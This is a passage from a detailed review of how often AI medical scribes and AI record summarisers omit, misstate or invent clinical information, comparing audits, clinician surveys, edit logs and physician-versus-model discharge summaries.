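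Verified errors appeared in 43.4% of notes on the British recordings, compared with 18.3% of notes on the scenarios with planted difficulties and 13.5% on the researchers' other scenarios. These consultations differ in several ways, so the cause is uncertain, but consultations scripted for a test may be easier for scribes than unscripted talk, even when researchers try to make them hard.

Fox and colleagues did not collect clinicians' notes of the same consultations, so it is unclear whether one note in three is better or worse than doctors manage on their own.

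### What the percentages are percentages of

Published omission rates run from about 3% to 86%, partly because researchers divide by different things. Take an invented set of 100 consultations. Each transcript has 150 sentences, and 30 facts from each belong in the note, with each fact in its own sentence. The scribe leaves out 60 facts, spread over 20 notes, and makes 40 errors of other kinds. The omission rate could then be any of these:

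- 0.4% of transcript sentences (60 of 15,000)
- 2% of the facts that belong in the notes (60 of 3,000)
- 20% of notes (20 of 100)
- 60% of errors (60 of 100)

All four are correct, but a vendor will probably prefer the first, which comes closest to the method of Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose work Fox and colleagues describe as vendor-affiliated. In that study, fifty doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes, and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. The two rates have different denominators, so the doctors did not necessarily find more than twice as many omissions as hallucinations. An omission rate of 3.45% would still mean about five omissions in a transcript of 150 sentences.

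Researchers most often quote the share of errors that are omissions, but this figure is easy to misread. If the vendor in the invented example eliminated 30 of the scribe's 40 other errors, the share would rise from 60% to 86%, although the scribe would omit as much as before. A high share may therefore mean that a product omits a lot or that it makes few other errors.

*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that two language models wrote from transcripts of five simulated ward rounds, in which doctors, nurses and other staff discuss a patient. The older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, left out 21.6% of the key facts, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, left out 9.3%. Omissions as a share of all errors fell proportionally less, from 70% to 47%, because the newer model also made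 fewer errors overall. Both models are now old, and the researchers did not test notes written by humans.

| Audit | Omission figure | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | errors |
| Biro | 83% and 54% | errors, by product |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | about 20% | facts on the checklist |
| Verma and colleagues | 15.5% (both models) | facts on the checklist |
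| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | verified findings |
| Fox and colleagues | 15.4% | notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% | transcript sentences |

The percentage of notes with an important omission is probably the most useful of these measures for a later reader, who reads one note at a time and wants to know whether she can rely on it. Few audits report this percentage. The 15.4% in the census is close to the 18% that physicians reported for their own notes in a live pilot, but the two studies used very different methods, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

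### How strict the reviewers are

Even with the same denominator, the result depends on what reviewers accept as an error. Fox and colleagues measured this by having Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of their candidate errors, from 115 notes, a second time with a different instruction. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same. The original instruction told the model to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. The new one told it to keep any candidate, even a minor or arguable one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

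| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction alone raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, nearly every note had an error. Changing the model had a smaller effect but still doubled the percentage of notes with an error.

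None of these figures is the true error rate, because there is no agreed standard for what a note must contain. Fox and colleagues also showed the clinicians who checked the findings 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, without telling them which these were. The clinicians considered all 13 to be genuine errors, which suggests that ordinary medical judgement is closer to the lenient instruction. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with anything a reviewer had flagged.

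Strict reviewing affects omissions more than most other errors. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check whether a note invented something by looking for it in the transcript. To uphold an omission, she must also decide that the missing fact mattered, and if she has to reject anything debatable, she can nearly always find an argument that it didn't. GPT-5.5 re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 26 of the rejections to judgements that the fact was immaterial or not required in such a note. It had served on the panel, so it was partly reviewing its own verdicts.

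It attributed another ten to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. The panel counted a fact as covered wherever it appeared, while other researchers require it to be in the right section. The stricter requirement makes sense if the reader checks only the allergy field, and the panel's rule if they read the whole note.

### Why the census found a smaller share of omissions

Fox and colleagues found a lower share of omissions (23.1%) than the earlier audits (54% to 86%), which they attribute to their method and not to better scribes. The strict panel explains only part of the gap, because omissions made up just 31.1% of the candidates in the re-reviewed sample before anyone had accepted or rejected them. The share did not exceed 34% under any of the four standards in the table.

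The way reviewers searched for errors probably matters at least as much. Anderson and colleagues started from a list of facts for each visit, roughly 60 judging by their error counts, and could record an omission for any of them. Fox and colleagues devoted one search to missing facts and most of the others to wrong content in the note. Their scribes also lacked patient records and so invented identities and dates, which made up 137 of the 618 findings. Excluding these would raise the share of omissions to about 30%.

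The scribes may also have improved. Anderson and colleagues ran their tests between December 2024 and February 2025, and Biro submitted his results in August 2024, whereas Fox and colleagues collected their notes in June and August 2026. Verma and colleagues found that replacing one model with the next can halve the omission rate. Fox and colleagues could test whether omissions have really fallen by running their review on notes from older products, but no one has done this yet.

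### What nobody says aloud

Most of these audits took their answer key from a recording or transcript, so a fact that nobody spoke could not count as an omission. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) built a scribe that used video as well as sound to find out how much this leaves out. Ten pharmacists wore camera glasses while they interviewed simulated patients about their medicines, with the packets in view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form with the patient's details and each medicine's name, strength, dose and purpose. The researchers tested it on 100 interviews with 2,160 items of information, first from the video and then from the sound alone.

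With video, the scribe got 98% of the items right. With sound alone it got 81%, and omissions rose from 10 to 358. Accuracy fell most for the medicine's strength and form, from 97% to 28%, because this information is printed on the packet and people often don't read it out. The medicine's purpose was 99% correct either way, presumably because people had to say it.

Omissions made up 87% of the scribe's errors when it had only audio, but 22% when it also had video. The model and the interviews were the same in both cases, so the drop came from adding video.

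The setting favoured video because the labels were new, the lighting was mostly good and every interview included the packets. The researchers also refined their instructions using video recordings, and acknowledge that doing the same with audio might have improved its results. A simpler remedy might be for pharmacists to read the labels aloud, in line with Kuhn's advice to state findings during the visit. Video improved accuracy on strength and form by 35 to 85 percentage points depending on the pharmacist, perhaps because some already read out more than others.

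Pharmacists wrote the reference answers, a second pharmacist questioned 45 of them, and a third changed 11. If those 11 were all errors, the human error rate was about 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for the scribe with video. But these were reference answers for a study, so the figure is probably a poor guide to how often a pharmacist on a busy ward makes errors.

The scribe also marked the items it couldn't find as missing. A pharmacist who sees that a tablet's strength is missing can check the packet. Other scribes sometimes invent the missing information. In one consultation in the census, a patient with chest pain was inaudible on the recording when answering a question about allergies. The note listed an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

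## What clinicians report from scribes in daily use

When doctors use scribes with real patients, researchers seldom have a script or recording to compare the notes with, so they rely on what clinicians report about their drafts and on logs of how much clinicians edit them. This evidence covers many thousands of visits, but it mostly captures omissions that somebody noticed.

### A pilot with 31 physicians

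Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of the drafts (4.7%) in a short survey. It asked about four kinds of error:

- **Accidental omission:** information that the physician would have included if she had written or dictated the note without AI.
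- **Hallucination:** information that nobody discussed and the AI made up.
- **Accidental inclusion:** something from the visit that the AI included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person.
- **Bias:** content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

Physicians reported omissions in 64 notes (18%), hallucinations in 41 (11.5%), accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%) and bias in four (1.1%). They had no concerns about 242 notes (68%). They also rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

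| Harm rating | Omissions | Hallucinations | Accidental inclusions | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Notes affected | 64 | 41 | 33 | 4 |

Most omissions were mild. In a typical omission rated 1, the draft didn't mention the patient's use of supplements. Seven omissions, in 2% of the rated notes, scored 4 or 5. In one of these, the draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and in another it left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed. Hallucinations were less common but more often serious, with nine of 41 rated 4 or 5. These numbers are too small to establish that a typical hallucination is more dangerous than a typical omission.

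Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the notes were free of significant errors, because only 19 contained an error rated 4 or 5. This treats errors rated 3 as insignificant, but one of their examples of a 3 is a draft that left out a discussion of safety at home and a recommendation of assisted living, which a caseworker arranging the patient's care would badly need. The results also group ratings of 0 with no concerns, so the count of 64 probably excludes omissions that physicians considered harmless.

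### What the 18% counts

The survey defines an omission by what the physician would have written, so it can include an examination finding that nobody said aloud. But a doctor who never records housing would not report that the note left out the patient's third-floor flat, even if the physiotherapist needs to know about it.

To notice an omission, the physician also has to remember the missing fact. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter came more than 21 hours after. Physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, but if they noticed them in only half of the affected drafts, the true figure was 36%. The pilot doesn't show how many affected drafts they missed, because nobody else checked the drafts against a recording.

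Physicians in the pilot may have been more attentive than usual because the survey asked them directly about omissions. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubts that this attention lasts in ordinary use. In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), he says that no human would be fully attentive to a fiftieth note after 49 perfect ones. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, told TechTarget, in *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, that reviewing drafts now takes up the time that scribes had saved, and that clinicians may have less time to review them if they are expected to be more efficient.

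### Which notes get a rating

If the 2% rate of serious omissions applied to all 7,545 notes, about 150 drafts would have had one. But the rated notes may not represent the rest. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days, but the median physician rated 11. Physicians may have skipped the survey on their busiest days, when they were also least likely to review drafts carefully, which would make the scribe look better than it was. They may also have been more likely to rate drafts that annoyed them, which would make it look worse. The pilot data don't show which effect was larger.

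The participants were early adopters, and three-quarters of them worked in family or internal medicine. The software dates from 2024, so newer versions may omit more information or less.

Clinicians also affect which notes a survey can cover, because they decide when to record and which drafts to keep. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of an emergency department network, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, of which 13,400 led to a signed AI note. If they abandoned some of the others because the drafts were poor, a survey of signed notes would miss those drafts. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians also select within a note, using the scribe only for sections where they consider it reliable.

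A pilot in Hawaii had a larger sample but also relied on self-report. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, followed 79 clinicians who used Abridge's scribe from December 2024 to February 2025. The clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes and rated 494, scoring accuracy (no hallucinations, for example) separately from thoroughness (no critical omissions). In the paper's table, thoroughness scored below 4 out of 5 in 95 notes (19%) and accuracy in 76 (15%). The paper's text gives slightly more favourable percentages for both. Omissions again seem to be the somewhat more common complaint, but we can't tell from a low thoroughness score what was missing or how much it mattered.

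### The randomised trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties. The researchers assigned a third of the physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third to another scribe, Nabla, and a third to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Its main outcome was the change in the time physicians spent writing notes, measured from computer logs.

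Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to DAX spent 1.7% less, which was not statistically significant. Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%, so the time differences are averages that include many visits without a scribe.

The researchers measured inaccuracies much less precisely, by asking physicians how often they had noticed clinically significant ones. On a five-point scale, the averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common inaccuracies were omissions and pronoun errors. Physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits, but the trial doesn't report what percentage of notes had an omission, because the researchers surveyed physicians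 instead of auditing the notes.

Randomisation makes the comparison of writing times fair, because the three groups should otherwise be alike, but it doesn't solve this problem. To learn whether scribes omit more than physicians do, the researchers would have needed to check notes from all three groups against what happened in the visits. The similar scores for the two products are weak evidence that they omit equally often, since "occasionally" could mean once a week to one physician and once a day to another.

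### What edit logs can show

Scribe software can measure how much physicians edit, without a survey, by automatically comparing the draft with the signed note. At Davis, the vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted and divided this count by the number of words in the final note. Taylor and colleagues obtained this percentage for 960 notes. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

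A note may go unedited because the draft was complete or because the physician did not read it, and the log shows 0% edited in both cases. According to Medical Economics, UCSF has no technical means of checking whether its physicians read drafts before signing them.

The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. Suppose a doctor reviewing the knee patient's draft adds "Bleeding stomach ulcer 2019 after a similar painkiller; avoid ibuprofen." These ten words prevent a dangerous prescription, but in a 400-word note they count as a 2.5% change, the same as ten one-word changes of style.

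Physicians may also edit a draft heavily without having found mistakes in it. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with edit data. Only three of these specialists took part, and the two sets of notes may not overlap, but a manager who measured errors by edits would have thought the scribe was performing poorly for them.

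*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* compared drafts with final notes and found that clinicians added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274. The additions could reflect widespread omission, though some may have been test results that arrived after the recording ended, or examination findings that nobody said aloud. By contrast, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly condensed and reorganised drafts.

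Partial omissions can also leave traces in clinicians' edits. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This would be expected if scribes tend to drop words such as "probably", but also if clinicians are more cautious in writing than they were in conversation. Separating the two explanations would require the recordings.

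Another approach is to classify edits by purpose. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which concerns AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, separates changes that most clinicians would make from personal preferences. In one example, a clinician restored a specialist's consultation and recommendations that the draft had left out. A vendor that classified edits this way could count restored omissions separately from changes of style, but the count would still exclude omissions that clinicians didn't notice.

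### Incident reports

The best-documented individual cases tend to involve false statements rather than omissions. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." In England, a press report collected under *Ambient AI in primary care* describes a patient whose scribe-written record gave the wrong MRI result. The hospital corrected it after the patient, a health professional, queried it. Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, has highlighted her case.

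Both were errors of commission, which left a statement in the note that someone could recognise as wrong. A patient who reads a note without her ulcer in it may assume the ulcer is recorded elsewhere. Incident reports therefore probably understate omissions relative to other errors. They also can't show how often either kind occurs, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

Ontario's officials counted omissions separately, but in simulated consultations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's (2026) summary of their results, scribes from 45% of vendors hallucinated, and scribes from 30% omitted information or documented it incompletely. The 30% may refer to the six vendors whose scribes missed mental-health details in both tests, rather than the 17 whose scribes missed them in at least one.

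### Patients' stories and clinicians' memories

A doctor can also sign a note that she considers complete although it lacks something that mattered to the patient. In a September 2026 review, Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell at the University of Edinburgh found that scribe notes tend to leave out the patient's own account of the illness, her values and concerns, and the small talk at the start of a visit, which can be informative, Medical Economics reports. The notes also omit gestures, silences and other unspoken signals.

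Whether these absences are omissions depends on the note's purpose. Someone adjusting a dose may not need to know that the patient is afraid of ending up like her mother, but a doctor trying to understand why she keeps refusing surgery does. The review also warns that patients may say less about drug use, domestic violence or mental health when software is recording. The record would then lack this information even if the scribe summarized the conversation perfectly.

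The evidence for these risks is thin. The review covers 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies, and acknowledges that its analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. Ekstrom likewise treats the loss of patients' stories as a hypothesis to test rather than an established harm of scribes.

The review also mentions clinicians who do not recognise their own notes or cannot remember the patient at the next visit. Medical Economics and epocrates, in *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), both describe these reports as anecdotal, but the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* does not. Doctors also forgot patients before they had scribes, and nobody knows how common the problem is or whether it is worse than with notes that clinicians type themselves. If scribes do weaken clinicians' memories, a clinician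 signing her notes could lose her main way of noticing what they leave out and have to rely on them as a later reader does.

### Time and burnout

Clinicians have good reasons to want scribes, although scribes save only a modest amount of time on average. A study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems compared those who adopted a scribe with those who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation (10%) and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall (3%). Medical Economics reports these savings per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Adopters also saw about half a patient more each week.

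Some studies report larger improvements in burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covers 263 clinicians in six health systems, reports that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Because the study compares the same people before and after, it can't separate the scribe's effect from other changes, such as the appeal of a new tool. The randomised trial, which is stronger evidence, also found improvements in burnout, workload and exhaustion, but Lukac and colleagues call for larger trials to confirm these secondary results.

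In Hawaii, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but the change was not statistically significant. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis that includes 13 studies of scribes, describes the evidence as limited. Its prediction intervals for burnout, which estimate the range of results to expect in a new setting, include the possibility of no benefit.

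The Hawaiian pilot also shows how far clinicians' impressions can differ from measurements. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. But in the logs for the most frequent users, after-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys included everyone and the logs only frequent users, but it is a reason to be cautious about clinicians' estimates of omissions too.

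Time savings also depend on how carefully clinicians review the drafts. Frequent users in Hawaii saved about a minute and a half per appointment. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician who skims her drafts will save more time than one who checks them, and in a time log the extra savings will look like a benefit of the scribe.

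## Expert reviews of AI summaries of patient records

An AI summary of a patient's record condenses notes that many people wrote over days or years. Its reader may never have met the patient, whereas the clinician who signs an AI scribe's draft was present for the one conversation it covers. To find out what record summaries omit, researchers usually ask physicians to compare them with the notes. Hospitals already have the notes, so researchers don't need to record conversations, but checking a chart takes far longer than checking a transcript.

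### How a chart differs from a conversation

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) splits the notes from 5,000 hospital stays into 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per stay. A model that summarises a stay has to choose among them, and repetition is a poor guide to importance. Doctors often copy passages from one day's note into the next, so a minor complaint may appear ten times. The knee patient's ulcer might be mentioned only once, in the admission note.

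Notes also contradict each other as doctors change their minds. Doctors may attribute a patient's breathlessness to pneumonia in the admission note and to her heart in a note two days later. A summary that repeats the first diagnosis is wrong, but one that gives only the second may leave out a doubt the next doctor needs to know about.

In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the hospital physician April Liang describes an AI summary that highlighted a patient's anaemia. It was not central to the stay, but the patient's primary care team needed to know about it. Liang finds such summaries most useful for complex patients whom she meets shortly before they go home. She also has the fewest memories of these patients to check a summary against, so she might not have noticed if it had left out the anaemia.

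The model may not receive the whole chart either. The tools described here mostly work from doctors' notes, so a laboratory result reaches the model only if somebody recorded it in a note.

### Summaries of emergency visits

The most widely cited omission rate for AI summaries of patient records comes from a fairly easy version of the task. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarize one doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. The notes were typically about 800 words long, and the summaries were about 235. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

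Two emergency medicine residents independently checked each summary against the note on ten aspects of the visit, such as allergies, examination findings and the plan. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors of any kind.

The residents described 64 omissions in their comments. Thirteen, the largest group, were abnormal examination findings, such as a heart murmur. Eight involved scans or X-rays, seven involved symptoms, and seven involved care in the department, mostly consultations with specialists. Less common omissions included allergies, a previous blood clot in the lung and a report of a suspicious injury.

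A senior emergency physician then scored how much harm each error could do, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Two omissions scored 4, which means potential for permanent harm. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and the other left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. The most dangerous error, which scored 6, was a hallucination that attributed a migraine patient's symptoms to a probable stroke.

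The low averages show that most errors were minor, but the scores depend on one physician's judgement of what might happen. Nobody used these summaries to treat a patient, so the scores can't show how often an omission would have caused harm.

### Comparisons with physicians' summaries

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2024), Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues counted omissions in physician and AI summaries of the same hospital stays by the same method, which the audits of scribes didn't do for consultations. They gave GPT-4 Turbo all the notes that preceded discharge for 100 stays of three to six days, and compared its summary of each stay with the physician's.

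Fourteen hospital physicians checked both accounts for errors against the full set of notes, with two physicians reviewing each stay. They didn't know which account came from the model.

| Errors per account | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model omitted about twice as much as the physicians did, but the small difference in hallucinations was not statistically significant. Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may have been true facts that they knew but hadn't written down earlier.

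Both the model and the physicians made serious omissions. On the same harm scale, six of the model's errors scored 4 or more, and five of those were omissions. Five of the physicians' errors scored 4, and all five were omissions. The average error was about equally harmful (1.35 for the model and 1.34 for physicians). Because the model made more errors, reviewers judged its summaries more harmful overall, with an average score of 0.84 against 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both averages are below the score for mere distress or inconvenience.

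Despite the omissions, the 22 reviewers rated the model's and physicians' accounts about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's accounts less comprehensive but more concise and coherent. The reviewers included primary care and nursing-facility physicians, who are typical later readers of a discharge summary. When judging comprehensiveness, they could compare the model's account with a physician's account of the same stay, but a later reader normally gets only one summary.

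A larger Dutch study found the same trade-off with a newer model, GPT-4o. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The model's summaries had median scores of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, while the physicians' summaries scored 5 for completeness and 4.5 for conciseness. The total scores were equal, but only because the total gives conciseness the same weight as completeness.

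Mehri and colleagues also asked whether reviewers would trust each summary in routine care. Both reviewers said yes for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. The physicians' summaries may have been better than usual, because only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finished letter to include.

Other comparisons favour the models more. In a New York University trial, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians who revised AI and physician summaries to meet a quality standard changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of their colleagues'. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, found that raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not left out important information. Models therefore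 don't always omit more than people do, but they did in the discharge comparison, which is the most direct count of omissions.

### A summariser inside the record system

The reviews so far used summaries that researchers had generated for a study. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool that Epic had built into its electronic records software. Ten physicians in San Diego tried it on recent patients' records in August and September 2024, before the hospital put it into use.

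The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Seventy-one were positive, 46 reported missing information, 20 reported confusing content and five reported hallucinations or other false statements. One summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered said so. Another left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient had changed medication.

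The physicians commented on whatever struck them and did not have to check every summary against the notes, so these figures are not error rates. The true percentage of summaries with an omission could be much higher than the 31% suggested by the 46 comments.

Another 27 comments concerned the limit on how much text the tool could process, which was 8,192 *tokens* (word fragments), including the summary itself. That is roughly 6,000 words, and one physician complained that only two notes had fitted. Newer models can process far more, so this cause of missing information should now be less common. Kahl and colleagues caution that more input can also worsen a model's output.

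The tool gave the model the same instructions for every reader, which probably caused some of the other omissions. Six of the physicians worked in emergency medicine and four in primary care, and the two groups needed different information from the same chart. Kahl and colleagues suggest separate instructions for each department.

### Ten weeks on a hospital unit

For ten weeks from August 2025, François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford tested their own tool, MedAgentBrief, on a 24-bed unit. Each night, it summarised every current patient's stay and emailed the draft to the physician in charge. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first draft from the admission history and the latest note, then revised it using the other notes in date order. The tool linked each statement to its source note and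 checked the draft for hallucinations.

The AI system produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the discharge summaries (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm if left unedited and that 11 could cause mild harm, though this was unlikely for nine of them. They thought the remaining draft was likely to cause moderate harm.

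That draft had a partial omission. It correctly said that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day course of treatment was over or that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection from an unrelated condition. A later reader could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk, so even the pilot's most serious rating was open to dispute.

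The drafts that physicians rated were probably not typical. Physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they had used but only 12 of the 165 they had not used. If physicians rejected drafts because of faults, the 25% figure is too low. The ratings also came from only 11 physicians on one unit, whose patients were less severely ill than many hospital patients.

According to TechTarget, most of the omitted content was plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the drafts mentioned with too little emphasis. A reviewer who only checked whether each fact appeared in the summary would not count the underemphasized details as omissions. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that some missing facts came from events after the overnight draft, or from laboratory and pathology data outside the notes. The model never received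 these facts, so better selection would not have prevented their omission.

Grolleau and colleagues say that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but the pilot, like the surveys of scribe users, counted only omissions that physicians noticed.

Physicians reported less burnout after the pilot, although the time savings were small and not statistically significant. The hospital kept the tool for another six months, then turned it off in April 2026 because its record supplier was about to introduce a similar one. The pilot's figures don't measure how much the replacement leaves out.

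### Why omissions outnumber hallucinations

In the emergency review, omissions were only slightly more common than hallucinations. In the pilot, they were more than 12 times as common.

| Review | Model | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Hallucinations | Omissions per hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, emergency visits (% of summaries) | GPT-4, June 2023 | 47 | 10 | 42 | 1.1 |
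| Williams and colleagues, hospital stays (errors per account) | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 7.6 |
| Kahl and colleagues (comments) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 46 | counted with hallucinations | 5 | 9.2 |
| Stanford University pilot (% of rated drafts) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 20 | 2 | 12.5 |

**Better models.** Newer models may keep closer to their sources, which would reduce hallucinations without necessarily reducing omissions. The best evidence comes from the emergency review, which also tested an older model, GPT-3.5, on the same notes with the same reviewers. The share of summaries with hallucinations fell from 64% with GPT-3.5 to 42% with GPT-4, but the share with omissions barely fell, from 50% to 47%. GPT-4 also wrote shorter summaries, which makes hallucinations less likely and omissions more likely. The pilot's citations would probably also reduce hallucinations more than omissions,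 because a tool can cite and check sources only for statements that appear in the draft.

However, this can't explain Kahl's result. The tool in his 2026 paper ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, an earlier version than the one in the emergency review, and the ratio was still about nine to one.

**Different definitions.** The emergency review's comments describe 48 hallucinations. In 15 of them, the model filled in a blank left where identifying details had been removed from the note, which would not happen on a ward. Another 24 concerned follow-up or advice on when to return, which was often sensible but wasn't in the note. Excluding both groups leaves nine hallucinations and 64 omissions, a ratio of about seven omissions to one hallucination. This recount is lenient, because some of the excluded hallucinations could cause harm. For example, a patient might wait for a rheumatology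 appointment that nobody had booked. Still, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination.

Researchers also differ in how they distinguish hallucinations from inaccuracies. One summary in Kahl's study described a heart valve as moderately narrowed, although the word in the cardiology note was "severe", and the study counted this as a hallucination. Under the emergency review's definitions, it would have been an inaccuracy, because the correct word was in the source. In the comparison using simulated primary care records, raters found 11 false statements in the AI summaries but labelled only one a hallucination.

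Most of the change disappears if inaccuracies and hallucinations are counted together. Physicians in the pilot reported omissions in 25 drafts and false content in 20 to 22, depending on how many drafts had both kinds of false content. In the emergency review, 47 summaries had omissions and 42 to 52 had false content. The discharge comparison found about 1.5 omissions for every false statement. Only Kahl's study has a much higher ratio, and some of the comments it classed as "confusing" may also have been about errors.

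The reviews also use different denominators, as the audits of scribes did. *CARE* (2026) cites omission rates from 3–4% of sentences to 47% of summaries in the emergency review.

The residents in the emergency review had to consider each kind of error for each part of the visit, whereas Kahl's physicians could comment freely. A physician who looks for a transplant assessment will notice if it is missing, but she may not doubt a plausible false statement unless she opens the notes, so free comments may undercount hallucinations. The pilot's reviewers were treating the patients and could compare the drafts with what they remembered. No study has given the same summaries to these different kinds of reviewer, so it is unknown how much the differences between them affect the errors they report.

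Newer models probably invent less, but they seem to have improved less in completeness. The physicians whose reviews produced the figures of 25% omissions and 2% hallucinations also found inaccuracies in a fifth of the summaries, so a hospital should not take the low hallucination figure to mean that almost everything in them is true.

### Reviewers have more time than readers

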